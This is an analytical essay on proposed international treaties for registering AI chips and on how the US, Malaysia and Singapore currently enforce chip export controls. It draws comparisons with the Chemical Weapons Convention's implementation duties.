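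The drafters assume that states would legislate. As precedents, they cite the US statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and the changes to the Clean Air Act that followed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. A state that passed no law would probably breach its duty to "ensure". The gap would matter more if a state had a weak law, with a trivial fine or no power to enter buildings. The other parties would then have to show a lack of due diligence, which Argentina failed to do in *Pulp Mills*. If the agreement had a specific clause, they could point to that instead. The simplest fix would be to extend Article IX to chips, so that one agency did both jobs and the same duty to impose deterrent penalties applied to both.

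As drafted, the penalties for hidden chips fall on the state. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It could also order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The state would have to open the building within 24 hours. But every challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The *Tentative Draft* avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council approve the visit.

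To compensate, the MIRI draft has the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, with access to everything the technical body collects. That may satisfy two countries with large intelligence services, but a smaller party would have to trust one of them to tell it about a violation.

### Who pays

Members of the Executive Council would fund the coalition's regular budget, so at first the United States and China would pay for the international staff. The MIRI draft does not require a party to fund its own agency, its chip inspectors or the domestic authorities that receive owners' reports. The closest provisions include a duty for parties to support research into better monitoring technology and permission for governments to compensate owners who hand over chips.

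Under the *Tentative Draft*, all parties would contribute to the central budget on a scale derived from the United Nations scale. States could also contribute voluntarily to other members' capacity-building, an arrangement loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's network of nuclear security support centres. This could help a small country train inspectors, but only if donors chose to pay. The clause lists beneficial uses of AI and information sharing among its purposes but does not mention chip registers.

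The omission is odd because the draft gives national authorities the hardest part of the search. Satellites and intelligence agencies can find a data centre with 100,000 chips. To find clusters of 20 or 50, officials must search sales records, visit offices and follow up tips from whistleblowers, which takes staff. The MIRI draft sets precise deadlines but includes no duty to hire anyone to meet them. Jones would require adequate resources, though without a way to measure them.

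Moving chips could also be expensive. The drafters suggest that the US government might use its power to take private property for public purposes, and the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires it to compensate the owners. A register that left chips where they were would avoid most of this cost.

### Two looser designs

Two years before the MIRI draft, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a much shorter treaty with the same 10²⁴ limit on training. Each state would have to tell "relevant international authorities" where its large concentrations of advanced chips are and how big they are. Miotti does not specify how many chips make a large concentration, so one state could report every site with 1,000 chips and another only those with 100,000, and both could claim to comply. The treaty sets no deadline for the first report and no interval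 for later ones. Who would receive the reports is also unclear, because the parties only promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency.

The reporting clause in Miotti's draft does not mention private owners. Each state accepts responsibility for regulating AI developers whose activities could threaten security, but a cloud company that only rents out chips might not count as a developer. The state would need information from that company to report accurately, and would have to work out for itself how to get it.

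Miotti's treaty comes closer than the MIRI draft to a national duty to provide resources for enforcement. Each state must take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, including "the development of the infrastructure required". A government with a registration law but no inspectors would struggle to show that it had done this. But the clause names no oversight body and sets no minimum level of resources, so most disputes would be about which measures are appropriate.

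The other design would rely on trade instead of a reporting duty. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge outlines a four-phase plan for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but does not draft treaty text. In the first phase, the United States and its allies would give each state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier, and chip makers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a registry. The second phase would add random audits and a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. Later chips would have built-in security features, possibly including a way to verify their location. Finally, members would withhold advanced chips from states outside the system.

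To keep buying chips, a state would have to track those it already had and convince an international AI agency that its domestic rules met common safeguards. Belfield argues that access is a lasting incentive because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state can't stockpile them and leave. This gives an importing country a reason to pay for a competent regulator even without a clause about funding. The agency could refuse to certify a country whose regulator had two employees and no inspectors.

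The incentive is much weaker for the countries that make the chips. The United States is unlikely to cut off its own companies just because their regulator is understaffed. China would probably be outside the agreement. Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, given US-China rivalry, China's objections to the export controls and American worries about espionage. A register without China would miss a large share of the world's chips, including many that Huawei makes. The MIRI drafters consider China indispensable for that reason.

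The designs compare as follows.

| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | By when | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Owners report to unnamed domestic authorities; states report their clusters | Coalition Technical Body | 120 days, then every 90 days; 14 days before a transfer | Executive Council members fund the central body; no duty to fund national bodies |
| *Tentative Draft* | States | An international superintelligence agency | The same deadlines | All parties fund the agency; voluntary contributions may support national capacity |
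| Miotti | States | "Relevant international authorities" | No deadline | No payer named; states must develop enforcement infrastructure |
| Belfield | Chip makers, sellers and resellers | A registry shared among allies | No date; first of four phases | No payer named for the registry |

### Objections and the drafters' replies

#### Sovereignty

The MIRI draft would take a lot of control away from governments. An international body could refuse to let a state move chips within its own borders. The Executive Council could amend the agreement by consensus, so at first two countries could change the obligations of all the others. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to surrender or disable all its covered clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other states could use sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

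The drafters reply that the structure reflects the distribution of power, since no agreement would work without the United States and China. Requiring fewer governments to approve a change also lets the rules keep up with the technology. Only parties to the agreement could own large clusters, which would give other countries a reason to join.

This explains fairly well why the United States and China might accept the terms. It explains less well why India or France would, since they would have to accept inspections and future amendments without a vote. The *Tentative Draft* gives every party a vote in a conference and reserves ten of the 15 council seats for elected members. But its council could approve inspections of American or Chinese data centres over their governments' objections, so the two powers might refuse to join. A treaty limited to registration would ease the problem, because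 it would not need advance approval of transfers or a power to shut clusters down.

#### Military chips

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have large computer clusters and do not want rivals to learn about them. Article V makes no exception for these, so a state would have to declare their location and size. The drafters offer some flexibility in how the coalition checks what the chips are doing, with more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors possible at sensitive sites. They admit that other parties may find this unfair. They also point out that states have declared very sensitive assets before, when the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified annex to a 1991 arms treaty.

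Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more pessimistic about such compromises. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have helped to tell underground tests from earthquakes, but they would also have created opportunities for spying. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed intrusive checks. Daley argues that AI makes this trade-off worse, because better analytical tools help inspectors detect violations but also help them infer secrets from the same data.

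A register alone reveals less than monitoring what chips compute, but a rival could still use it to learn how much computing power an army has and where to attack it. The 1963 precedent suggests that governments might address this by exempting military chips, but a state could then hide a forbidden project by giving it to the defence ministry.

#### Concentrated power

A government that knows the location of every large cluster, monitors training runs and tracks AI researchers could abuse that knowledge. The MIRI draft acknowledges this risk but argues that having no agreement is worse, because a private company might then build superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people. It adds that narrow powers, transparency and multilateral controls could limit abuse by governments.

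The comparison will persuade only readers who think superintelligence may arrive soon. The safeguards are more widely relevant, but the draft does little to make them binding domestically. It protects whistleblowers and confidential information, yet no article requires a court or parliament to supervise the domestic agency. The risk is also smaller if the agency only keeps a register, because most of the draft's worrying powers come from its limits on training and research.

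### Political support for a binding agreement

The MIRI drafters accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. As of mid-2025, they judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that governments could start with less demanding steps. In their staged plan, the two countries would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips at home. They would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres, and other states could make voluntary disclosures. Binding limits would follow only after both countries had tested the verification methods. Chip declarations would start early and become stricter over time, which seems more realistic than requiring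 a full register on day 120 of a new treaty.

In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The American position rules out something like the Coalition Technical Body. The Chinese position is friendlier to international institutions, but supporting a cooperation body doesn't commit a government to admit foreign inspectors or list its chips.

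Interest elsewhere grew during 2026. In September, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü is a former head of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. A week later, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcoming the calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building but asking for practical solutions. Such speeches help put a treaty on the agenda, but they do not require anyone to count chips.

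International lawyers wrote about the subject at about the same time. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argued that technology executives' own warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they added that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit.

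Daley accepts that both countries might want early warning of each other's progress, and imagines an agreement under which national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. But Daley thinks whether countries would join depends on how long a technological lead lasts. Each side gains from knowing what the other is doing if a lead of a few months soon disappears, but if the lead could become permanent, the country in front has little reason to join, and better verification will not change that. Martin and Kelly's case for restraint is hardest to make in that case. A chip register is less demanding for the leader than a cap on training, so it might still work despite some disagreement about how long a lead would last, although a government that expected to win outright would still have reason to hide how many chips it had.

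## How states enforce chip export controls now

None of these agreements is in force, but governments already try to control where AI chips go. The closest working system is US export control, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The main difference from a treaty is that the United States writes the rules alone and then asks other states to help enforce them. Malaysia and Singapore, for example, have no vote on rule changes and breach no treaty if they ignore the rules.

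Export controls also cover fewer chips than a register would. They apply when a chip leaves the United States or moves between foreign buyers, so BIS would not normally learn about a chip that a cloud company buys and installs in Virginia. A treaty on chip ownership would have to cover those chips too.

### Licences, end-user checks and re-export rules

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter states what it is sending, to whom and for what use, and officials refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Until January 2026, officials reviewed applications to export certain advanced chips to China with a presumption of refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review and set conditions for approval. Among other conditions, the recipient must show that its security procedures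 are sufficient, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance. The policy requires these commitments from companies but none from the buyer's government.

The licence duty also depends on a company's ownership. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS confirmed that a firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever the firm itself is. The rule dates from November 2023. Exporters therefore already have to ask who ultimately owns a buyer, as Jones would require for the register.

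In an end-user check, a US official visits a foreign buyer to find out whether it is a real business and, if the goods have already shipped, whether it still has them. The official needs the host government's consent. A government that refuses breaks no obligation, although BIS can respond by denying licences to buyers it cannot check.

Under re-export rules, US controls still apply to a chip after it has gone abroad. If a Malaysian company sells its chips to an Indonesian one, the sale may need a BIS licence even though no American takes part. A sale between two companies inside Malaysia, which US law calls an in-country transfer, may need one too. Another rule extends the controls to goods that foreign factories make with US technology, including Nvidia chips that TSMC produces in Taiwan.

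Re-export rules are the part of the system most like a chip register, since they still apply after a chip changes owners. But BIS learns of a resale only if the seller applies for a licence or somebody reports it. There is no general duty to report every sale, as there would be under Jones's seven-day limit, and no list of current owners to correct.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years the controls did not cover renting chips. The law firm Wiley says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use a Malaysian data centre to rent chips that it could not have bought without a licence.

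BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows this gap. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

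According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is nearly 50 times the 16 H100s at which the MIRI draft would require a declaration.

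For example, a data centre in Malaysia would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a company with a parent in Shanghai, because the chips total 15.8 million units. It would still need one if it split the chips between two sites that share work as one network, because the rule counts linked data centres together. If it started with other customers and added the Chinese one later, that change of use would need its own licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.

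To comply with export controls, data centres and chip exporters have to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. They collect much of the information that a register of renters would hold, but each company keeps its findings, and the government sees them only in a licence application or an investigation.

#### The five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports, so an American cloud company in Johor can receive chips without the licence that a local competitor needs.

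BIS did not publish its evidence for choosing these five countries (Bureaucracy Times, *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026). The announcement came during an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that officials suspect of export violations, but the rule does not mention the company.

Commerce also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It may respond with import restrictions, more licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Commerce itself decides whether a country has tolerated evasion, and the accused state can contest that decision only through diplomacy. Under a treaty, a state accused of lax supervision could argue before a court or council that it had exercised due diligence.

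According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS still has to find the staff to enforce the rule.

### The bureau's money and staff

BIS received $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, and asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Only part of the bureau's budget pays for enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Jeffrey Kessler (2026), who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

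| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Congress may not grant the full 2027 request. BIS (2025) asked for $303 million for 2026 and got a little over three-quarters of it. For 2027, a Senate Appropriations Committee bill would provide $414.2 million, close to the request (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

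The number of officials abroad appears to have doubled in a year. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 overseas export control officers in June 2025 and a plan for 30. Kessler's later figure of 25 "enforcement officials" may include people whom that count left out. Even 25 officials is a small number, because they also have to watch every other controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The random inspections that CNAS proposed for a million chips abroad would require about 460 checks a year, or about 18 per official, and the officials have no register from which to draw a random sample of chips.

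Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that more agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported. Recent totals support this. By Kessler's account, penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, more than the bureau's budget for 2026. But most of the money comes from a few large settlements. Kessler named three, with Applied Materials ($252 million, over chip-making equipment), Cadence ($95 million, over chip design software) and Bosch ($36 million, over micro-electronics and car software). All three are large, solvent companies that want to keep their business in the United States, whereas a regulator can collect little from a shell company that has already sold its chips.

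Even the United States has trouble determining how much enforcement is enough. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that funded positions at the Bureau of Industry and Security grew from 403 to 585 between fiscal 2013 and 2024. It also found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and assessed its staffing needs one budget at a time. A treaty that required adequate resources could also require each state to publish a staffing plan, which other parties could compare with the number of chips in that country.

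### How many chips get past the controls

Nobody has an official count of smuggled chips. The 2025 CNAS paper estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because the estimate was inferred from reported cases and other indirect evidence. The MIRI drafters' estimate is also very broad.

A recent criminal case suggests that the bottom of the CNAS range is too low. Kessler told Congress that BIS agents had helped obtain an indictment of three people over a "multi-billion dollar" scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. At $40,000 a chip, $2 billion would buy 50,000 chips. The true number would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts, and the scheme may have run beyond 2024, but this case alone probably involved more than 10,000.

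The median estimate is less than 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Even so, a single cluster of 140,000 H100s, running at half its top speed for 16-bit numbers, would need only about 13 hours to perform the computation that trained DeepSeek-V3. A register that was 99% complete could therefore miss enough chips for a serious secret project, especially if one owner held most of the missing 1%.

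Enforcement continued through the autumn. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported in late November that federal investigators were examining whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips, and that Commerce had restricted seven Asian firms. It also described documents showing that the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. A partner government might reasonably ask why it should spend money stopping shipments to China when the United States licenses some itself.

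### Malaysia's permit rule

A partner state can restrict chip exports at short notice under a law it already has, as Malaysia did in 2025. On 14 July, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone exporting US-origin high-performance AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia to another country, would need a permit, effective immediately. The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" clause for goods that are not on the country's list of controlled items. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipment. The ministry said it was also considering adding the chips to the list.

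Malaysia did not need a new law because it used the catch-all clause, but this left a legal weakness. The ministry described section 12 as requiring exporters to notify when they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the goods, but the announcement covered all US-origin AI chips. An exporter that skipped the permit could argue in court that it suspected nothing. Adding the chips to the list would remove that defence, and a chip treaty should probably require listing for the same reason.

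The permit rule also covers fewer transactions than the US controls do. The table shows how each would apply to a Malaysian company with 1,000 H100s in Johor.

| What the company does | Malaysian permit rule | US rules since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the chips to a buyer in Indonesia | Permit, with 30 days' notice | Licence, unless the buyer qualifies as US-owned |
| Sells them to another company in Malaysia | Nothing required | Licence, with the same exception |
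| Rents them all to a company with a Chinese parent | Nothing required | Licence |
| Keeps them for its own use | No duty to report the holding | No general duty to report the holding |

Malaysia controls what leaves the country, while BIS claims authority over sales and rentals inside it but has very few people there to enforce its rules. The last row would matter most for a register, because neither government would receive a routine report if the Johor company's chips disappeared.

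Sixteen months after the announcement, BIS put Malaysia on its list of five higher-risk countries anyway. BIS did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether chips had continued to leak through Malaysia under the permit rule or whether BIS doubted that the ministry could enforce it. Either way, Malaysia had adopted a control that the United States wanted, and its companies still needed licences. Other governments may conclude that cooperating early brings little reward.

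### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore used fraud law instead. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that Dell and Supermicro had been lied to about who would finally use servers they sold to companies in Singapore. The authorities believed that the servers contained Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia. Prosecutors put the transactions at about $390 million. The offence can carry up to 20 years in prison.

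Singapore used fraud law to act against the false statements without having to prove a breach of US export controls or accept that US rules apply on its territory. Its government has said that it has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral measures, but it does enforce controls agreed by groups of states.

This approach works only when somebody lies to a supplier. A company that told Dell the truth, or bought from a seller who never asked, would not have committed fraud. Still, the charges show that a country can punish false information about chips severely under ordinary criminal law. If a treaty obliged each state to make false register entries a crime, many governments could comply by extending an offence they already have.

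### Location checks in Congress

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose this requirement and let it choose among several methods, including on-site audits and signals from the chip.

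In the signal method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A reply within five milliseconds means the chip is at most about 750 kilometres away, because even at the speed of light a signal could not make a longer round trip in that time. Hong Kong is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server this quickly cannot be in Hong Kong. The check gives only a maximum distance, so it can distinguish Johor from Shenzhen but not two buildings in Johor. It also does not identify who owns or rents the chip, so a register would still need reports from owners.

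The industry disputes whether this is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is only moderate evidence because he has an interest in the bill's success, but it fits with how simple the timing method is in principle.

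Rehman points out that the bill's audit option calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knows when auditors are coming can have the right number of chips in the building that day. The CNAS sampling calculation also assumes that inspectors choose chips at random, so audits on a fixed schedule would have much less statistical value.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its prospects had improved. Lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the measures for the first time. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*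 (Faisal, 2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three export-control bills, so Scott's was the last approval needed. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

### Offers to partner states

#### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* (2025), the rule offered access to the most advanced US models and large clusters of chips to destinations and companies willing to accept certain safety and security measures.

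The rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. Eighteen close allies could buy fairly freely, and countries under arms embargoes were largely shut out. Most others faced a national cap equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, not counting small orders or sales to BIS-approved data-centre companies. The administration said that a government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. Approved data-centre companies would have had to meet baseline security standards from January 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025).

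This offer was closer to a treaty bargain than any the United States has made since. An extra 50,000 H100s would have been worth about $2 billion at $40,000 each, and a government might well have paid for a few dozen inspectors to get them. Industry and US allies protested, and in May 2025, the month the rule's main duties were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it. Because no government had to decide whether to accept the offer, its failure is little evidence of whether countries would improve supervision in return for chips. It does show how quickly a government can withdraw a unilateral offer, which matters to a country deciding whether to set up a permanent agency in return.

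#### Pax Silica

The US State Department's current initiative on AI supply chains is Pax Silica, which began in December 2025. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that ten states endorsed the initiative's latest document, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to coordinate how they protect technology and infrastructure for advanced AI, and proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. The declaration doesn't specify how they will carry this out.

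Singapore endorsed the Pax Silica declaration on the same day that BIS announced the rule placing it among the five higher-risk countries. The other four, including Malaysia, have not signed the declaration. So Pax Silica consists mostly of countries that BIS considers less risky, and joining did not exempt Singapore from the licence requirement.

The funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and semiconductor infrastructure, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had provided or the department had spent. A separate project offers up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. The system would compare shipping records with customs declarations and pick out high-risk shipments for inspection. This project comes closest in the programme to paying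 for another country's enforcement. However, as of mid-November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money, and the official listing showed estimated funding of $0.

### Whether the agencies for a treaty already exist

A supporter of the present system could argue that it already provides most of what a treaty would need. Malaysia has a statute, a notice period and a ministry that issues permits. Singapore's police and prosecutors have brought a large case. Data centres that serve foreign customers now have to find out who owns those customers. On this view, a treaty would only need to add a register and connect the existing offices to it, which would be much cheaper than building a new agency in each country.

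That argument is right about legal powers but much less convincing about daily work, because export control offices are set up to examine goods crossing a border. They don't keep lists of who owns the chips in local data centres or send people to count them. Malaysia could give its trade ministry that job, but the ministry would need technicians and investigators whom a permit office does not otherwise employ.

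Weak motive is a bigger obstacle to enforcement than poor organisation. Malaysia benefits from data centres through investment, construction and demand for electricity, and stricter checks could send some of that business elsewhere. The United States benefits most when a diverted chip is stopped, while the local government pays for the inspection and deals with the annoyed investor. Commerce can threaten countries that tolerate evasion, which may well persuade a government to announce a permit rule. Threats are less likely to produce good inspectors, because US officials can't easily tell whether a foreign agency is trying, and BIS has only 25 enforcement officials abroad to check.

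A treaty could improve the bargain by making it reciprocal. The United States would have to register Microsoft's and Amazon's chips on the same terms it wanted for a company in Johor, and could not drop the arrangement as easily as it dropped the diffusion rule. Reciprocity might make supervision easier for Malaysia's government to defend, but it would not fund the work. The amounts need not be large. The $250 million the State Department intended for the Pax Silica Fund would pay for more than 20 years of the inspection programme that CNAS costed.

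## The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to pass laws and name a national authority

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, is reciprocal, unlike US export controls. Its 193 parties have all given up chemical weapons, and each must also control its own chemical companies, which make and use many substances that could be used in weapons. The treaty's body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), collects declarations from the parties and inspects their factories. The MIRI drafters treat the Convention as a precedent. It is useful for judging how such duties work in practice because there are more than 20 years of figures on how many states passed the laws they had promised.

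### What Articles VI and VII require

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII National Implementation Measures* gives the text of the article on domestic law. Under its first paragraph, each state must adopt "the necessary measures" to implement the Convention. It must:

- prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing what the Convention prohibits states from doing, and pass criminal laws to that effect
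- not permit such activities in any place under its control
- extend those criminal laws to its nationals abroad.

The clause on nationals abroad applies only to natural persons (human beings). Britain must be able to prosecute a British chemist who makes nerve agent in another country, but the clause does not require the same for a British company. A chip treaty that copied this wording would leave out companies, which are the most important chip owners. If an American cloud company hid chips in Johor, such a clause would not require the United States to act against it.

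Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that "not permit" requires a state to act, and compares it to the duty to "prohibit and prevent" in the Biological Weapons Convention. A court might be less strict, and could well read "not permit" as an obligation of conduct, as the ITLOS chamber read "ensure".

Sims also wants national laws to bind soldiers, government scientists and the politicians who instruct them. Section 37 of the British law does this by applying the rules to people in public service as to everyone else, and Australia and Canada had already passed similar clauses. A chip law would also need such a clause if the defence ministry's chips are to appear on the register.

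Article VII also requires states to give each other legal assistance, put the safety of people and the environment first, keep the OPCW's confidential data secret and help its staff. Under paragraph 4, each state must designate or establish a national authority as the "focal point" for contact with the OPCW and the other parties. Under paragraph 5, it must tell the OPCW which laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

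Article VI, which deals with industry, lets states use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes but requires them to adopt the measures necessary to ensure that nobody under their jurisdiction uses them for anything else, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site (*Article VI Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention*). Three lists, called schedules, determine how closely the OPCW monitors each chemical. A state must first declare its relevant chemicals and facilities within 30 days after the Convention enters into force for it, and must make further declarations every year. It must also give inspectors access to the facilities.

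#### Keeping national lists up to date

Researchers expect the definition of an AI chip to need regular updating, and the Convention shows how slowly national laws can follow changes to a treaty. In November 2019 the parties agreed to amend Schedule 1, the list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the amendments bound every party from 7 June 2020. Five years later, only 82 of the 193 parties had implemented them, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). Another 12 were working on it. The remaining 99 had either not acted or not reported any action to the OPCW.

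The delay depends partly on how each country drafted its law. Some laws refer to the treaty's schedules, so a change can take effect without a new vote. Others copy the schedules into a statute, a regulation or a national control list, which officials then have to amend. Negotiators of a chip treaty could ask states to refer to its definition instead of copying it, although some constitutions may not let an international decision change the scope of a domestic crime.

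### A national authority without a guaranteed budget

Neither Article VI nor Article VII requires a state to fund its national authority. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019), a guide for governments, says that these authorities need appropriate money, staff and knowledge to be effective. But its checklist classes funding and staffing a national action plan as a best practice, while states have a legal obligation to pay what they owe the OPCW in full and on time.

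Each state also decides the size, structure and mandate of its national authority, according to the OPCW's web page on national implementation. In a country with no chemical weapons and little or no declarable industry, one or two people inside an existing ministry can be enough. A country with a large industry may need a separate agency.

This flexibility is sensible for a treaty that includes both China and Tuvalu, but it leaves the other parties with no standard for judging whether an authority is too small. The annual declarations partly make up for this, because a state that cannot collect its companies' figures will miss a fixed deadline, which is easy to prove. But an authority with two employees could meet every deadline by forwarding whatever companies send it. The guide lists checking those figures against other sources as another best practice. If a chip treaty had the same gap,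 a cloud company that owned 50,000 chips could report 40,000, and the regulator could pass that figure on without checking it.

### One company's declarations in the United Kingdom

Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, a British company that used five tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2024 would have to give the government any information it requested and admit OPCW inspectors. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in some inks and dyes, but it is on Schedule 2 because it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. The British national authority, part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, contacts about 350 organisations a year to collect such information, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

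The company would enter its figures in the authority's secure online database. The authority would combine them with those from other organisations and send them to the OPCW through a separate secure system. States must declare past activities within 90 days of the end of the year, in this case by 31 March 2025, and the United Kingdom submitted its declaration on 18 March. The company would also have to forecast its use for 2026. States must send these forecasts for Schedule 2 chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins, and the United Kingdom sent its forecast on 23 September 2025, almost six weeks early.

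The OPCW could then send inspectors to compare the declaration with what the factory does. Between 2016 and 2025 it carried out 11 Schedule 2 inspections in the United Kingdom, where about ten organisations a year declared such chemicals, so a typical declarant could expect a visit about once a decade. In 2025 the OPCW carried out five inspections of all kinds in the country, and the department reports that all of them ended with no unresolved issues.

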